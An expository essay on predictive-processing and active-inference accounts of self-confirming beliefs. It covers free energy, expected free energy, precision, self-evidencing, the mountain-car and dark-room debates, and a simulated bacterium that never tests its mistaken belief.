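# How self-confirming beliefs stabilise behaviour: predictive-processing and active-inference accounts

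## How acting on a belief can supply its own evidence

Predictive processing is a family of theories in cognitive science which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the difference between what it predicted and what arrives. Active inference extends this idea from perception to behaviour by proposing that an agent also acts so that its observations fit its model of the world. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed active inference together with the free energy principle, a more general mathematical account of systems that keep themselves in existence. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists simulations of reading, navigation, eye movements, visual neglect and addictive choice, among many others.

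An active-inference agent partly creates its own evidence, because its beliefs guide its actions, which determine much of what it observes next. A belief is self-confirming when it leads to behaviour whose results do not contradict it. Such a belief can be true or false, and it can help or harm the agent. The same loop applies to learned values, because a value that guides behaviour also shapes the experiences that might have led the agent to revise it.

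### Two ways to remove a mismatch

A woman sits down to work expecting coffee in the mug on her desk, but when she lifts the mug, it is light. She can resolve the mismatch by changing her belief and concluding that she must have forgotten to make any. Or she can change the world to match her belief by going to the kitchen and filling the mug, after which it is as heavy as she expected. *Book review* (Lundh, 2026), which discusses Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook on active inference, gives a similar pair of examples. Someone who mistakes a frog for an apple looks again and corrects the belief, while someone in an overheated room opens a window.

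Predictive processing began as an account of how beliefs are corrected. According to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain*, each level of the cortex sends predictions to the level below, and only the part of the input that those predictions missed travels back up. The brain perceives by adjusting its hypotheses until little of this prediction error remains. Bodily movement also reduces prediction error, but it does so by changing the input to match the prediction. The nervous system predicts the sensations that a movement would produce, and the reflexes bring those sensations about. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes action as "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy".

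Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue in *A tale of two densities* that the core of active inference is choosing a policy, meaning an action or sequence of actions open to the agent, and that working out the present state of the world is one step in that choice. They object that some authors get the emphasis wrong by treating active inference as predictive processing with movement added.

Active-inference accounts also distinguish the generative model from the generative process. The generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states and its own actions produce its observations. The generative process is the actual world that produces them. The woman's model links a light mug to an empty one and gives coffee a high probability on working mornings. The process includes the real mug, the kitchen and perhaps a colleague who drank the coffee. She learns about the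 process only through her observations, and her model of it may be wrong.

"Belief" here means a probability distribution over something unknown. It need not be a conscious opinion, and even a bacterium can have one. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston is similarly careful to say that the brain looks as if it were making sense of its input under a model of how that input arose.

### Free energy

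Both ways of removing a mismatch lower one quantity, the free energy. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, write it as

F = KL[Q(x) || P(x|o)] − ln P(o)

Here o is the observation and x is everything the agent does not observe directly, such as whether there is coffee in the mug. Q(x) is the agent's current belief about x, and P(x|o) is the belief it should have under exact Bayesian inference, given its model and the observation. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far Q(x) is from P(x|o); it is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. P(o), also called the model evidence, is the probability of the observation under the agent's model. Its negative logarithm, −ln P(o), is called surprise or surprisal and is large when the observation is improbable.

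Since the KL term is never negative, free energy is never smaller than the surprise. The theory uses this upper bound because an agent can compute it from just its own belief, its model and the observation. Computing the surprise directly requires P(o), a sum over every possible cause of the observation, which is infeasible in any rich environment.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the woman's model gives a full mug a probability of 0.8. A full mug feels heavy nine times in ten, and an empty one feels light nine times in ten. The probability that the mug feels light is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the surprise when it does is −ln 0.26, about 1.35. If she still believes "full" with probability 0.8, when Bayes' rule now supports only 0.31, the KL term adds 0.52 and free energy is about 1.86. Updating her belief to 0.31 reduces the KL term to zero and free energy to 1.35.

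Perception cannot reduce free energy any further, because it revises only Q, and P(o) depends only on the model and the observation. To get below 1.35, she needs a different observation. She fills the mug and lifts it again, and this time it is heavy, an observation to which the same model gives a probability of 0.74. Once she has updated her belief, free energy is about 0.30. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that, in general, an agent can raise the evidence for its model only by acting.

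The argument holds for one observation under one fixed model. Over many mornings the model can change, and after enough empty mugs a light one will surprise her less. This slower process works only for expectations that learning can revise, and in active inference some expectations can't be revised that way.

### Preferences written as expectations

Most theories of decision give an agent beliefs about what will happen and a separate reward or utility for each outcome. Active inference instead represents what the agent wants as what it expects, using a probability distribution over observations called a prior preference. On this account, a human body expects its blood to be at about 37 °C. A reading of 40 °C is improbable under the model and therefore surprising, so the body acts to correct it. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias built into the model.

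They also give the agent infinite confidence in its innate preferences, so no observations can shift them. A long fever, for example, does not teach anyone to expect a body temperature of 40 °C. Tschantz and colleagues allow preferences to be learned from experience as well as supplied by evolution. A learned preference could in principle change again, and how firmly it holds depends on the same mechanisms that govern other learned beliefs.

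Lundh doubts that a bacterium has beliefs about what is likely to happen, and he warns against reducing values to beliefs, since a prescription is not a description. The technical sense of "belief" answers the worry about bacteria but does less to answer the one about values, because a single distribution now represents both what the agent expects and what it prefers. When an observation falls short of that distribution, −ln P(o) doesn't show whether the agent predicted badly or failed to get what it wanted. An agent that treats the expectation as a preference will respond by trying harder, while one that treats it as a forecast will revise it.

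### Scoring plans before carrying them out

Free energy applies to an observation the agent already has. To choose between policies it needs a score for observations that have not happened yet, and expected free energy supplies it. For a policy π,

G(π) ≈ − E[ln Q(x|o,π) − ln Q(x|π)] − E[ln P(o)]

where E is an average over what the agent predicts will follow if it adopts the policy. The first average is the information gain: how much the agent expects the outcome to reduce its uncertainty. The second is the instrumental value: how well the predicted outcomes match the prior preferences. Both enter with a minus sign, so G is minus information gain minus expected log preference, and lower is better. Information gain can concern the present state of the world (is the café open?) or the lasting parameters of the model (how good is its coffee in general?).

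The formula is approximate. Da Costa and colleagues derive a longer version with an extra term for the expected gap between the beliefs the agent will form and the exact beliefs under its model. This term is never negative, and the usual formula omits it on the assumption that the gap is close to zero.

Another invented case shows how the two values trade off. A man's prior preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to good coffee and 0.1 to bad. His usual café serves a good cup six times in ten, and he knows this rate exactly, so he has nothing left to learn there. A new café is either excellent (nine good cups in ten) or poor (one in ten). The table shows the scores for visiting each café, first for a man who thinks the new one is equally likely to be excellent or poor, then for one who is 95 per cent sure it is poor.

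| Policy and belief | Predicted chance of a good cup | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual café | 0.60 | 0.984 | 0 | 0.984 |
| New café, even odds that it is excellent | 0.50 | 1.204 | 0.368 | 0.836 |
| New café, 95 per cent sure that it is poor | 0.14 | 1.995 | 0.080 | 1.915 |

On preference alone, the open-minded man would stay with his usual café, but he chooses the new one once he also considers information gain. The confident man stays away because he expects a worse cup and expects to learn little from it. The second reason matters more for what follows. An agent estimates information gain from its own model, so a confident mistake lowers the apparent value of the test that would expose it. If the new café is excellent, the confident man would learn a lot there, but his calculation doesn't reflect this.

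How often he tries the new café depends on how he turns scores into choices. In the scheme of Da Costa and colleagues, the probability of a policy is proportional to e raised to the power −G, and the agent takes the most probable action, so he never goes. If he instead chose at random according to those probabilities, he would go on about 28 per cent of mornings and would soon test his belief. Multiplying G by four before the conversion would make his choices more decisive and cut that to about 2 per cent.

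### Precision and counts

Precision is the inverse of variance, and it measures confidence in a belief or a piece of evidence. Suppose someone believes that a room is at 20 °C and a thermometer reads 24 °C. If the belief and the reading are equally precise, and both uncertainties are normally distributed, the revised estimate is 22 °C. If the belief is nine times as precise as the reading, the estimate moves only to 20.4 °C, because the same four-degree error gets less weight.

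Hohwy explains that a system should weight prediction errors by the reliability of the signal, because a large error in a very noisy signal is no sign of a bad model, and a model that followed every fluctuation would predict worse. The brain therefore has to estimate how reliable its signals are as well as what they indicate. Those estimates can be wrong, and an agent that mistakes a reliable signal for noise will learn little from it.

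Over longer periods, confidence builds up through counts of past experience, which determine both a learned probability and how slowly it changes. In the discrete models that Da Costa and colleagues describe, the agent keeps one count for each pairing of a hidden state with an observation and adds to the counts at the end of every trial. The learned probability of an observation in a given state is its count divided by the sum of the counts for that state. An agent with one count for "coffee" and one for "no coffee" puts the chance of coffee at one half, and one more cup raises it to two thirds. With fifty counts on each side, the same cup raises it only to 51/101, or about 0.505.

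The counts only increase, so the agent grows steadily more confident and its beliefs become harder to change. Da Costa and colleagues regard this as harmless while the environment stays roughly constant, and they describe a separate procedure, Bayesian model reduction, that can undo it when the environment changes. Two other features of the rule also bear on self-confirmation. The agent adds no counts for the results of actions it never takes. It also assigns each observation to the state it believes it was in, so if that belief is mistaken, good evidence is counted towards the wrong state.

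### Self-evidencing

Hohwy took the term "self-evidencing" from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. In his example, you look out of the window, see a footprint in the snow, and conclude that there was a burglar because that best explains the footprint. If asked for evidence of the burglar, you point to the same footprint. This reasoning is circular but not mistaken, and much of science and everyday inference follows the same pattern.

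The circle becomes vicious only when the origin of the footprint is in doubt. If someone suggests that hoaxers made it, you cannot dismiss the suggestion by saying that there was a burglar, because the footprint was your only reason to believe in the burglar, so you need evidence from somewhere else.

Hohwy applies the pattern to the brain as a whole. When a model explains its sensory input well, that input is evidence for the model, and an agent can also seek out input that its model would explain. In this literature, self-evidencing means acting and perceiving in ways that raise the evidence for one's own generative model. An example is someone who already suspects a burglar and goes to the window to look for footprints. She may find the snow unmarked, a risk she would avoid by making the footprints herself, but either action would raise the model evidence if it succeeded.

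A whole agent can get evidence only through its own senses. Hohwy accepts this and calls the mind inferentially secluded, but he also holds that the world corrects it through prediction errors. In his later book, *The self-evidencing agent*, he returns to the charge of circularity and argues that self-evidencing permits accurate beliefs alongside a pragmatic, self-serving element.

Hohwy holds that he can defend the free energy principle by conceptual and mathematical argument, but says of the specific theories about brains that "the empirical jury is still out". Kathryn Nave, in *A Drive to Survive*, denies that the principle illuminates what sort of being we are. The models of self-confirming belief do not depend on such a broad claim for the principle. They show what would happen to an agent that learned and chose by these rules, but experiments are needed to test whether people or machines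 do so.

### Three routes to a self-confirming belief

One belief can confirm itself in quite different ways. Suppose a woman has decided that her new neighbour is unfriendly.

A woman who expects a man to be curt with her may make that belief true. She greets him curtly, he takes offence, and from then on he is curt with her. Her observations are accurate and her forecast is correct. She has changed the generative process, and the evidence for her model has risen because the world now produces what the model predicts. She may still be wrong about why he is curt, for example if she attributes it to his character when he is warm with everyone else in the building. More evidence of the same kind will not reveal this error; she would have to behave differently and see how he responded.

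She may avoid the test that would refute the belief. She takes the back stairs, never speaks to him and so never finds out that he is good company. Here the belief affects her choice of policy, through expected free energy, but does not change the neighbour. The man who avoids the new café is in the same position. By Bayes' rule, a single good cup would raise his probability that the café is excellent from 5 to 32 per cent, but he never drinks one. Tschantz and colleagues use the term "bad bootstrap" for this loop, in which a poor model leads to actions whose data keep the model poor.

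She may also receive contrary evidence and discount it. Suppose the neighbour knocks with a cake, and she concludes that he wants a favour. Unlike the woman on the back stairs, she has observed something that counts against her belief, but the belief hardly changes because she gives the observation too little precision or attributes it to a different cause. This is sometimes the right response, because neighbours do sometimes want favours. It goes wrong, as in Hempel's vicious circle, when her only reason for suspecting his motive is the belief that the cake is evidence against.

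The same person can do all of this in one week, and it may look to others like a single stubborn opinion, but the remedies differ. Putting her in a lift with the neighbour would help if she had only been avoiding him, but would do little if she saw every kindness as a ploy.

### Stability, truth and benefit

A belief that keeps being confirmed is not necessarily true or good for the agent who holds it. A belief is stable if it survives the agent's ordinary experience and recovers from small shocks. Whether it is true depends on the generative process, and whether it benefits the agent depends on what she would have gained by believing and doing something else.

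The body's expectation of 37 °C is kept stable by regulation, is true of a healthy person, and is necessary for her survival. The curt woman's forecast about her neighbour is also stable and true, but it deprives her of a friend. The café-goer's belief is stable but false, and it results in bad coffee. False beliefs can also be useful. In the simulations of Tschantz and colleagues, some agents act well partly because their models misdescribe the environment, having been fitted to the needs of action and only loosely to the facts. A true belief can also be fragile. Someone who rightly thinks a café is excellent after two good cups has so few observations to support the belief that one bad visit may send her back to her old café, where she will learn nothing more about the new one.

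## Goals built in as expectations: the mountain car and the dark room

An active-inference agent pursues a goal by expecting it and then acting until the expectation comes true. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) demonstrated this with a simulated agent that expected to move like a Lorenz attractor, a system of equations whose solutions loop endlessly around two lobes. Without action or outside forces, everything in the agent's surroundings came to rest at a single point. But the agent allowed for deviations of only about 0.00034 from the motion it expected, so stillness produced a large prediction error, which it removed by moving. It traced the two lobes even when an outside force pushed on it. When its action was switched off, it drifted around the resting point under the same force.

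The agent's model was wrong about its surroundings, but it correctly predicted the agent's path, only because the agent acted on the model. Friston and his co-authors then tried the idea on a task with a definite goal.

### Learning to expect the hilltop

The mountain-car problem is a standard test in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to park on the hill to its right, but its engine is too weak for the steepest stretch. *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* reports a simulation in which a car that applied full throttle towards the target never got past that stretch. The car has to move away from the target first, reversing up the opposite slope so that it gains enough momentum on the way down to climb the hill.

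Friston and colleagues offered no reward for reaching the top. They first built a training environment with forces that depended on the car's position and velocity, and tuned these forces until a car left to itself would, in the long run, spend almost all its time at the parking place. From the valley floor, the forces carried the car back up the left-hand slope, then forward through the valley and up to the parking place, where it stayed.

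The agent first experienced this world with its controls off. In each of sixteen trials of 32 time steps, the experimenters pushed the car with a random force that the agent knew about, and the agent sensed the car leaving the target and coming back. The agent already had equations of the right form and only had to learn their parameters. After the trials, its estimates roughly matched the true values, and it had learned that a car in this landscape ends up on the hill.

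For the test, the experimenters removed the helpful forces and turned the controls on. The agent still expected the landscape to carry it to the target, though it no longer would. Wherever the car's motion differed from the prediction, the agent used the engine to make up the difference. The car backed away from the target, gathered speed, climbed the hill and parked. Since the hilltop was no longer a natural resting place, the agent had to keep applying a small force to stop the car from sliding back.

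The paper presents this as solving a benchmark problem in a handful of trials, whereas learning by reward can take hundreds or thousands. The comparison is uneven because the training world already contained the solution. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could say they had "done all the hard work" themselves. They reply that the agent only had to optimise its model of the world, not a policy, and that the desired states were in the experimenters' minds, not the agent's. That describes the simulation fairly, but the goal still comes from whoever designs the training.

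### Wind and loss of confidence

Friston and colleagues repeated the test with a strong, smoothly varying wind that the agent did not expect, and the car still parked. The agent used the engine to apply a force nearly equal and opposite to the wind. Its estimates of the situation showed no trace of the wind, because its actions cancelled the effects before perception had to account for them. This gives good control but keeps the agent unaware of the disturbance. Similarly, someone who always holds the steering wheel slightly to the left to keep a car straight may be slow to notice that the wheels are misaligned. The simulated agent could not notice the extra effort at all, because its model contained no variable for its own action.

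The experimenters then gradually lowered the agent's confidence in what it had learned. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum, and then parked. With less confidence, it kept rocking at the bottom of the hill in a fixed pattern. With less still, it stopped working against gravity. Friston and colleagues liken this to the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease and suggest that dopamine may encode this confidence, or precision, though a simulated car is not evidence about patients. The result is more directly relevant to the theory of goals, because what the agent had learned about the landscape stayed the same throughout, and the precision of that learning determined whether the agent acted on it or followed its sensory input instead.

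### Value as the logarithm of probability

Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, give a general account of behaviour like this. They start from the fact that a living thing keeps within a limited range of states: a fish stays in water and a mammal stays warm. Suppose someone followed an agent for a very long time and recorded the share of time it spent in each state x. That share is the long-run distribution, p(x), and Friston and Ao define the value of a state as its logarithm:

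V(x) = ln p(x)

A state that the agent occupies ten times as often as another therefore has a value about 2.3 higher. Value in this sense is surprise with the sign reversed.

Random disturbances constantly spread an agent out over its possible states, and the long-run distribution can stay the same only if the agent's average motion brings it back as fast as the disturbances disperse it. Friston and Ao write this average motion as

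f = (Γ + Q)∇V

Here ∇V points in the direction in which value rises most steeply, and Γ measures the strength of the random disturbances. The part of the motion that contains Γ climbs towards more probable states. Q is an antisymmetric matrix, and its part of the motion circulates among states of equal probability, as a planet might circle without getting nearer to its star. Circulation leaves value unchanged, so along the average motion

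dV/dt = ∇V · Γ∇V ≥ 0

On average, then, behaviour flows towards states that the agent occupies more often, and only disturbances push it away from them. The circulating part of the flow explains how the mountain car can start by driving away from its target. A state in this problem includes velocity as well as position, so a car moving fast in the wrong place may be closer to parking than one standing still near the target.

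Reinforcement learning explains behaviour in the opposite order. Rewards or costs determine the value of each state, and the agent acts to reach states of high value. Friston and Ao define a state's value by how often the agent occupies it, so a state can have a high value without being good for the agent. A prisoner serving a life sentence spends most of his time in a cell, and by this definition the cell is among the most valuable places in his world. Friston and Ao have evolution in mind, and an organism that frequented deadly states would not survive. That connects frequency with survival, but not necessarily with welfare.

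The definition also doesn't specify how a designer can give an agent a particular goal. Friston and Ao address this in a second mountain-car simulation that needs no training world. They assign a cost to every position, positive everywhere except at the target, and build it into what the agent expects about friction. Where the cost is positive, the agent expects to speed up in whatever direction it is already moving, and at the target it expects heavy friction to stop it. The real friction is the same everywhere, so the agent uses the engine to make up the difference. The car roams the valley until it comes upon the target, then stays there. In another version, from *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, the agent already knows the constraints of its world and works out how to reach the target within a single trial. Each version puts the goal in a different part of the agent's expectations,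 but in all of them a person chose the hilltop as the target.

### How hard an agent defends an expectation

A one-dimensional example, invented for illustration, shows how confidence affects behaviour. Let x be a single quantity, such as the temperature of a room, that an agent expects to stay near m. It corrects deviations in proportion to their size, while random shocks push x about:

dx = −k(x − m)dt + √(2D)dW

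The first term is the agent's correction, with k as its strength. The second stands for the shocks, with D as their strength and dW as a small random step. In the long run x follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance D/k. Its logarithm is

V(x) = −k(x − m)²/(2D) + constant

The slope of V is −k(x − m)/D, and multiplying it by D gives the correction term. This is Friston and Ao's formula with Γ = D and no circulation, since circulation needs at least two dimensions.

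An agent that expects x to stay within a given spread must therefore correct at a matching rate. The table compares a loose expectation with a tight one for D = 1.

| Expected spread (standard deviation) | Required k | Time for a disturbance to halve | Lasting shift under a steady push of 1 | Average squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.77 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 4 |

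The tighter expectation is sixteen times as precise, and the agent corrects deviations from it sixteen times as strongly. The agent recovers from disturbances in a sixteenth of the time, and a steady push such as a wind moves it a sixteenth as far. But its average squared correction is sixteen times as large. If the shocks grow stronger, k has to grow in proportion to keep the same spread.

The calculation assumes that the agent can carry out the correction it needs. Friston and Ao make the same assumption when they equate the motion an agent predicts with the motion that occurs. This assumption can fail for the mountain car because its engine has a maximum force. An agent that expected to drive straight up the hill would not reach the top, however precise its expectation.

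### Attractors in the world and attractors among beliefs

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. In the test world, the parking place is an attractor among states of the world only because the agent keeps acting. Friston and colleagues switched learning off before the test, so the agent's belief about the landscape could not change. They say it would be interesting to see the agent adapt to the new world, but they did not try it. The simulation therefore shows a fixed belief producing the behaviour that fulfils it, but does not show whether an agent that continued learning would keep the belief.

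A belief is an attractor if the agent returns to it after contrary experience. Attractors among beliefs and attractors among states of the world can exist independently. For example, a gambler may regain faith in his luck after every loss, even though his bank balance doesn't return to any particular level. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 °C without holding any belief that experience could change.

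In an agent that both learns and acts, the two kinds can support each other, which Friston and Ao call circular causality. Their equation for V describes only how states move under a given set of expectations. Finding out which beliefs are stable also requires describing how the expectations change.

### The dark room

One objection to the theory is that agents who avoid surprise should find the most predictable place they can, such as a dark, silent room, and stay there. Friston et al. (2009) say that friends and colleagues invariably raise this objection when they first hear the theory. They reply that this behaviour describes going to bed fairly well. But the sleeper cannot stay there forever, because she will eventually become dehydrated or short of blood sugar, and those states are surprising.

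*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton argues that if surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the theory implies that every agent should seek the dullest place it can find. But if agents can have any model of the world, he says, then any behaviour can count as avoiding surprise, and the theory is true by definition.

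Friston replies by separating two quantities. H(s) measures how variable the sensory input is, and it is close to zero in a dark room. According to the theory, agents reduce H(s|m), the average surprise of the input under the agent's model m. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is dark 5 per cent of the time outdoors and always dark in the room. Darkness has a probability of 5 per cent under one agent's model and 95 per cent under a cave-dwelling agent's model.

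| Agent | Average surprise in the dark room | Average surprise outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Expects darkness 5 per cent of the time | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Expects darkness 95 per cent of the time | 0.05 | 2.85 |

The first agent finds the uniform room far more surprising than the varied world outside, so it leaves. The second stays, and Friston points out that some animals are adapted to life in caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* goes further and treats the whole problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

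This answers the simple version of the objection, but the answer depends entirely on the 5 per cent figure in the table. Clark similarly argues in the conversation that what surprises an agent depends on the shape of its prior expectations, and that the principle of avoiding surprise does not determine that shape for a human being. Friston accepts that there is a tautology and compares it with the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist.

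The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone press this complaint in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They begin with the obvious reply that anyone in the room would get hungry and leave. But hunger is itself predictable, as the philosopher Colin Klein had argued in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018). Lying there with his eyes shut, Klein could predict that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If he starves as predicted, he has no prediction error to remove, so something else has to make the hunger unacceptable, such as a firm expectation of being fed.

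Sun and Firestone grant that an agent that predicted "I don't linger in dark rooms" would leave. But they worry that such an answer can explain anything. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the sound of cars without any reward, Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" then explained nothing.

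The charge applies to anyone who infers an expectation from a piece of behaviour and then uses that expectation to explain the same behaviour. It doesn't apply to the mountain car, because the experimenters fixed the expectation first and the car could have failed to park. To explain human behaviour in the same way, a researcher would need evidence of a person's expectations from a source other than the behaviour being explained.

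A second reply appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* that the problem arises from considering only the present moment. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period will accept some surprise now in exchange for information that reduces it later, so it leaves the dark room to explore. Researchers can test such models against behaviour such as eye movements. The reply works only if the agent is uncertain about what lies outside, because an agent already sure there is nothing to learn there has no such reason to leave.

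Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, add that people replay songs they know by heart, and that a terminally ill patient may take the trip she always wanted, with little time left to use anything she learns. They also object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long term is. Seth and his co-authors had conceded that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, and they defend the free energy principle as a framework that is valuable for the testable models it generates. This defence gives up much of the claim to explain everything about the mind.

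Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and propose a different diagnosis. They trace the paradox mainly to the assumption that an agent's model should accurately describe the world. The mountain car supports this diagnosis, because its model was accurate in training but not in the test, and it climbed the hill because it falsely expected a helpful landscape. If the agent had learned the true forces of the test world and expected nothing else, it would have predicted that the car would stay in the valley and would have had no error to act on.

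### Can an expectation do the work of a desire?

On the ordinary view, a woman drinks because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. Clark, whom Sun and Firestone quote, replaces the desire with a prediction that she is drinking. She could remove the prediction error by picking up the glass, but she could also remove it by dropping the prediction, which might be easier than finding water. A theory that uses only prediction has to explain why she drinks instead of dropping the prediction.

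One answer is that she cannot revise the prediction. Sun and Firestone take the idea of a "stubborn" prediction, one that resists evidence, from Yon and colleagues' *The predictive brain as a stubborn scientist* (2019). They then cite Klein, who doubts that this helps. People go without water when they learn that it is unsafe, are fasting for religious reasons or are on hunger strike. If the prediction is "I drink when I am thirsty", these people seem to have revised it. One could add an exception for each case, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and a prediction with enough exceptions merely describes what people do.

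*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, treats goals and beliefs as the same kind of state, differing in how easily evidence changes them. It drops the requirement that a goal be immune to evidence. An expectation works as a goal as long as the agent is confident that it can bring about the expected state. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may work to live up to that image, but when she finds that she is not so good, the goal becomes an ordinary belief that she can correct. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the body's expectation of food. Some bodily expectations are innate and highly precise, while others gain precision through social learning or through repetition, as habits do.

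The mountain car behaves as this account predicts: when the precision of its expectations was lowered, it stopped driving itself and was passively carried along. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite placebo research in which confident expectations of relief affected responses to pain as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varied with how confident the subjects were. These results show that expectations can bring about what they predict, but not that every desire is an expectation.

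Van de Cruys and colleagues call such goal-like predictions optimistic. Sun and Firestone object to the word and imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip and a thermostat keep every bodily quantity at its ideal level. Few people would want to stay there, so their optimistic predictions would have to include friends, hikes and much else. But an ascetic might optimistically predict a day of solitary meditation, and another person a feast, so we have to know what someone wants to tell which of her predictions are optimistic. Proponents of the theory could drop the word and refer only to precise expectations, but they would still have to explain why a particular person has the expectations she does.

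Klein's archived but unpublished letter *Predictive Processing* (2020) raises a more practical difficulty. An animal has to respond quickly to an approaching lion, and a system that learns only how wrong its guesses were may need many rounds of guessing. The error signal can carry more detail to reduce the number of rounds, but that removes much of the efficiency that made prediction attractive. Klein accepts that error signals work well in some tasks, such as controlling movement. He argues that a formula can fit behaviour perfectly without describing the mechanism that produces it. This limits what the mountain car can show about brains, but the simulation still proves that an agent can pursue a goal without a reward.

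Pessimistic predictions pose the most serious problem for the theory. Sun and Firestone describe a man who knows himself well enough to predict that he will drink too much on an evening out, so he asks his friends to keep an eye on him and takes less cash. If he acted to fulfil his prediction, he would drink more. Similarly, people who expect a stock-market crash do not usually try to cause one. Precision alone does not solve the problem, because the drinker may be very sure of his pessimistic prediction.

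The 2009 mountain car has no defence against the problem, because it has only one set of expectations about its motion and acts to fulfil them. A confident expectation of rolling into the valley would have driven it there. Agents that score plans by expected free energy are better off, because they keep the outcome they predict from each plan separate from the outcome they prefer. In an example with invented numbers, the man's prior preferences give a moderate evening a probability of 0.9. He predicts a 20 per cent chance of one if he goes out as usual and a 70 per cent chance if his friends watch him. If neither plan offers anything to learn, the first scores about 1.86 and the second about 0.76. Lower is better, so his pessimism about going out as usual leads him to ask his friends to watch him.

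The theory promised one kind of state but again has two. The prediction attached to each plan acts as a belief and the prior preference acts as a desire, even though both are probability distributions. Sun and Firestone could fairly say that this brings desire back under another name. Separating the two is still useful for studying self-confirming beliefs, because it shows that a gloomy forecast is harmless as long as the agent keeps it out of its preferences. An agent that learns its preferences from what usually happens to it may fail to do this, and could end up working to bring about an outcome it once only feared.

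## A simulated bacterium that never tests its mistaken belief

An agent that keeps its forecasts separate from its preferences can still hold on to a mistaken belief, because its forecasts determine what it tries and therefore what it learns. The mountain car could not show this because it had stopped learning before it was tested. Tschantz and colleagues simulated a bacterium that learns while it acts. Whether it recovered from a mistaken belief depended on how it chose its actions.

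### Run or tumble

Real *E. coli* bacteria find food with two movements. A bacterium runs straight ahead when the concentration of an attractive chemical rises in the direction it is facing. Otherwise it tumbles, which leaves it facing a random new direction. Tschantz and colleagues used this behaviour as a convenient test case, not as a realistic account of bacteria.

The simulated bacterium moves through a continuous space, but it observes only whether it is facing up the chemical gradient (positive) or down it (negative). It correctly treats these observations as reliable, but it has to learn how running and tumbling in each kind of gradient affect what it will observe next. It starts with random beliefs and revises them by adding to its counts of what follows each action. It has a prior preference for positive gradients and looks only one step ahead.

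The study compared four ways of choosing actions. One group of agents minimised expected free energy, which here combined instrumental value with information gain about the effects of their actions. A second group considered only instrumental value, a third considered only information gain, and a fourth acted at random.

After a period of learning, Tschantz and colleagues placed each bacterium 400 units from the source of the chemical and let it move for 1,000 steps without further learning. During this test every agent chose by expected free energy, because agents that act at random or only for information have no reason to approach the source. Any difference in the results therefore came from what the agents had learned. The researchers averaged over 300 learned models for each strategy and each length of learning. Agents that had learned by expected free energy, by information gain or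 at random finished closer to the source the longer they had learned, and the expected-free-energy agents needed the fewest learning steps. The purely instrumental agents hardly improved.

### The belief that survives

To find out why, Tschantz and colleagues let the agents learn for 4,000 steps and then checked whether each one moved more than 50 units towards the source. All the agents trained with the other three strategies did, but 36 per cent of the purely instrumental agents did not. Extending the learning to 10,000 steps did not change these results.

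The researchers then examined one of the failed models, chosen at random. This bacterium believed that when it was facing up the gradient, running was less likely than tumbling to keep it facing that way. In fact, running up the gradient nearly always keeps a bacterium facing that way, while tumbling does so only about half the time. Because the bacterium preferred a positive gradient, it tumbled even when it was already facing the right way. It never ran, so it never got the evidence that would have refuted its belief.

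This is the bad bootstrap in its simplest form. The bacterium gathered plenty of evidence about tumbling, so its beliefs about tumbling could become quite accurate. It was mistaken only about the action it didn't take. Game theorists use the term self-confirming equilibrium for a stable state like this, in which agents' beliefs agree with everything their own behaviour reveals.

The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a bacterium that overestimates the value of running down the gradient will run, find that it is still facing the wrong way, and lower its estimate. An agent that acts only on instrumental value therefore tends to lose its overestimates and keep some of its underestimates.

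The loop also requires the bacterium to always take the action it rates more probable. The study's main text describes this rule, but the pseudocode draws the action at random according to the probabilities the bacterium assigns. An agent that drew at random would run occasionally and, over thousands of steps, would have many chances to discover its mistake. The persistent failures therefore fit the rule in the main text much better.

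### Accurate about its own behaviour

A stuck agent may see little sign that anything is wrong. In another test, Tschantz and colleagues let agents learn for 300 steps. Over the next 1,000 steps, they compared the agents' predictions about self-chosen actions with their predictions about random actions, scoring both against a reference model with the same structure but unlimited training data.

The purely instrumental agents had the least accurate models overall but made the smallest errors about the actions they chose. The random agents' errors were the same for chosen actions as for actions overall, because they chose at random. Agents that sought only information made the largest errors about their chosen actions, because they kept choosing the actions they had modelled least accurately. The expected-free-energy agents fell between the instrumental and information-seeking agents.

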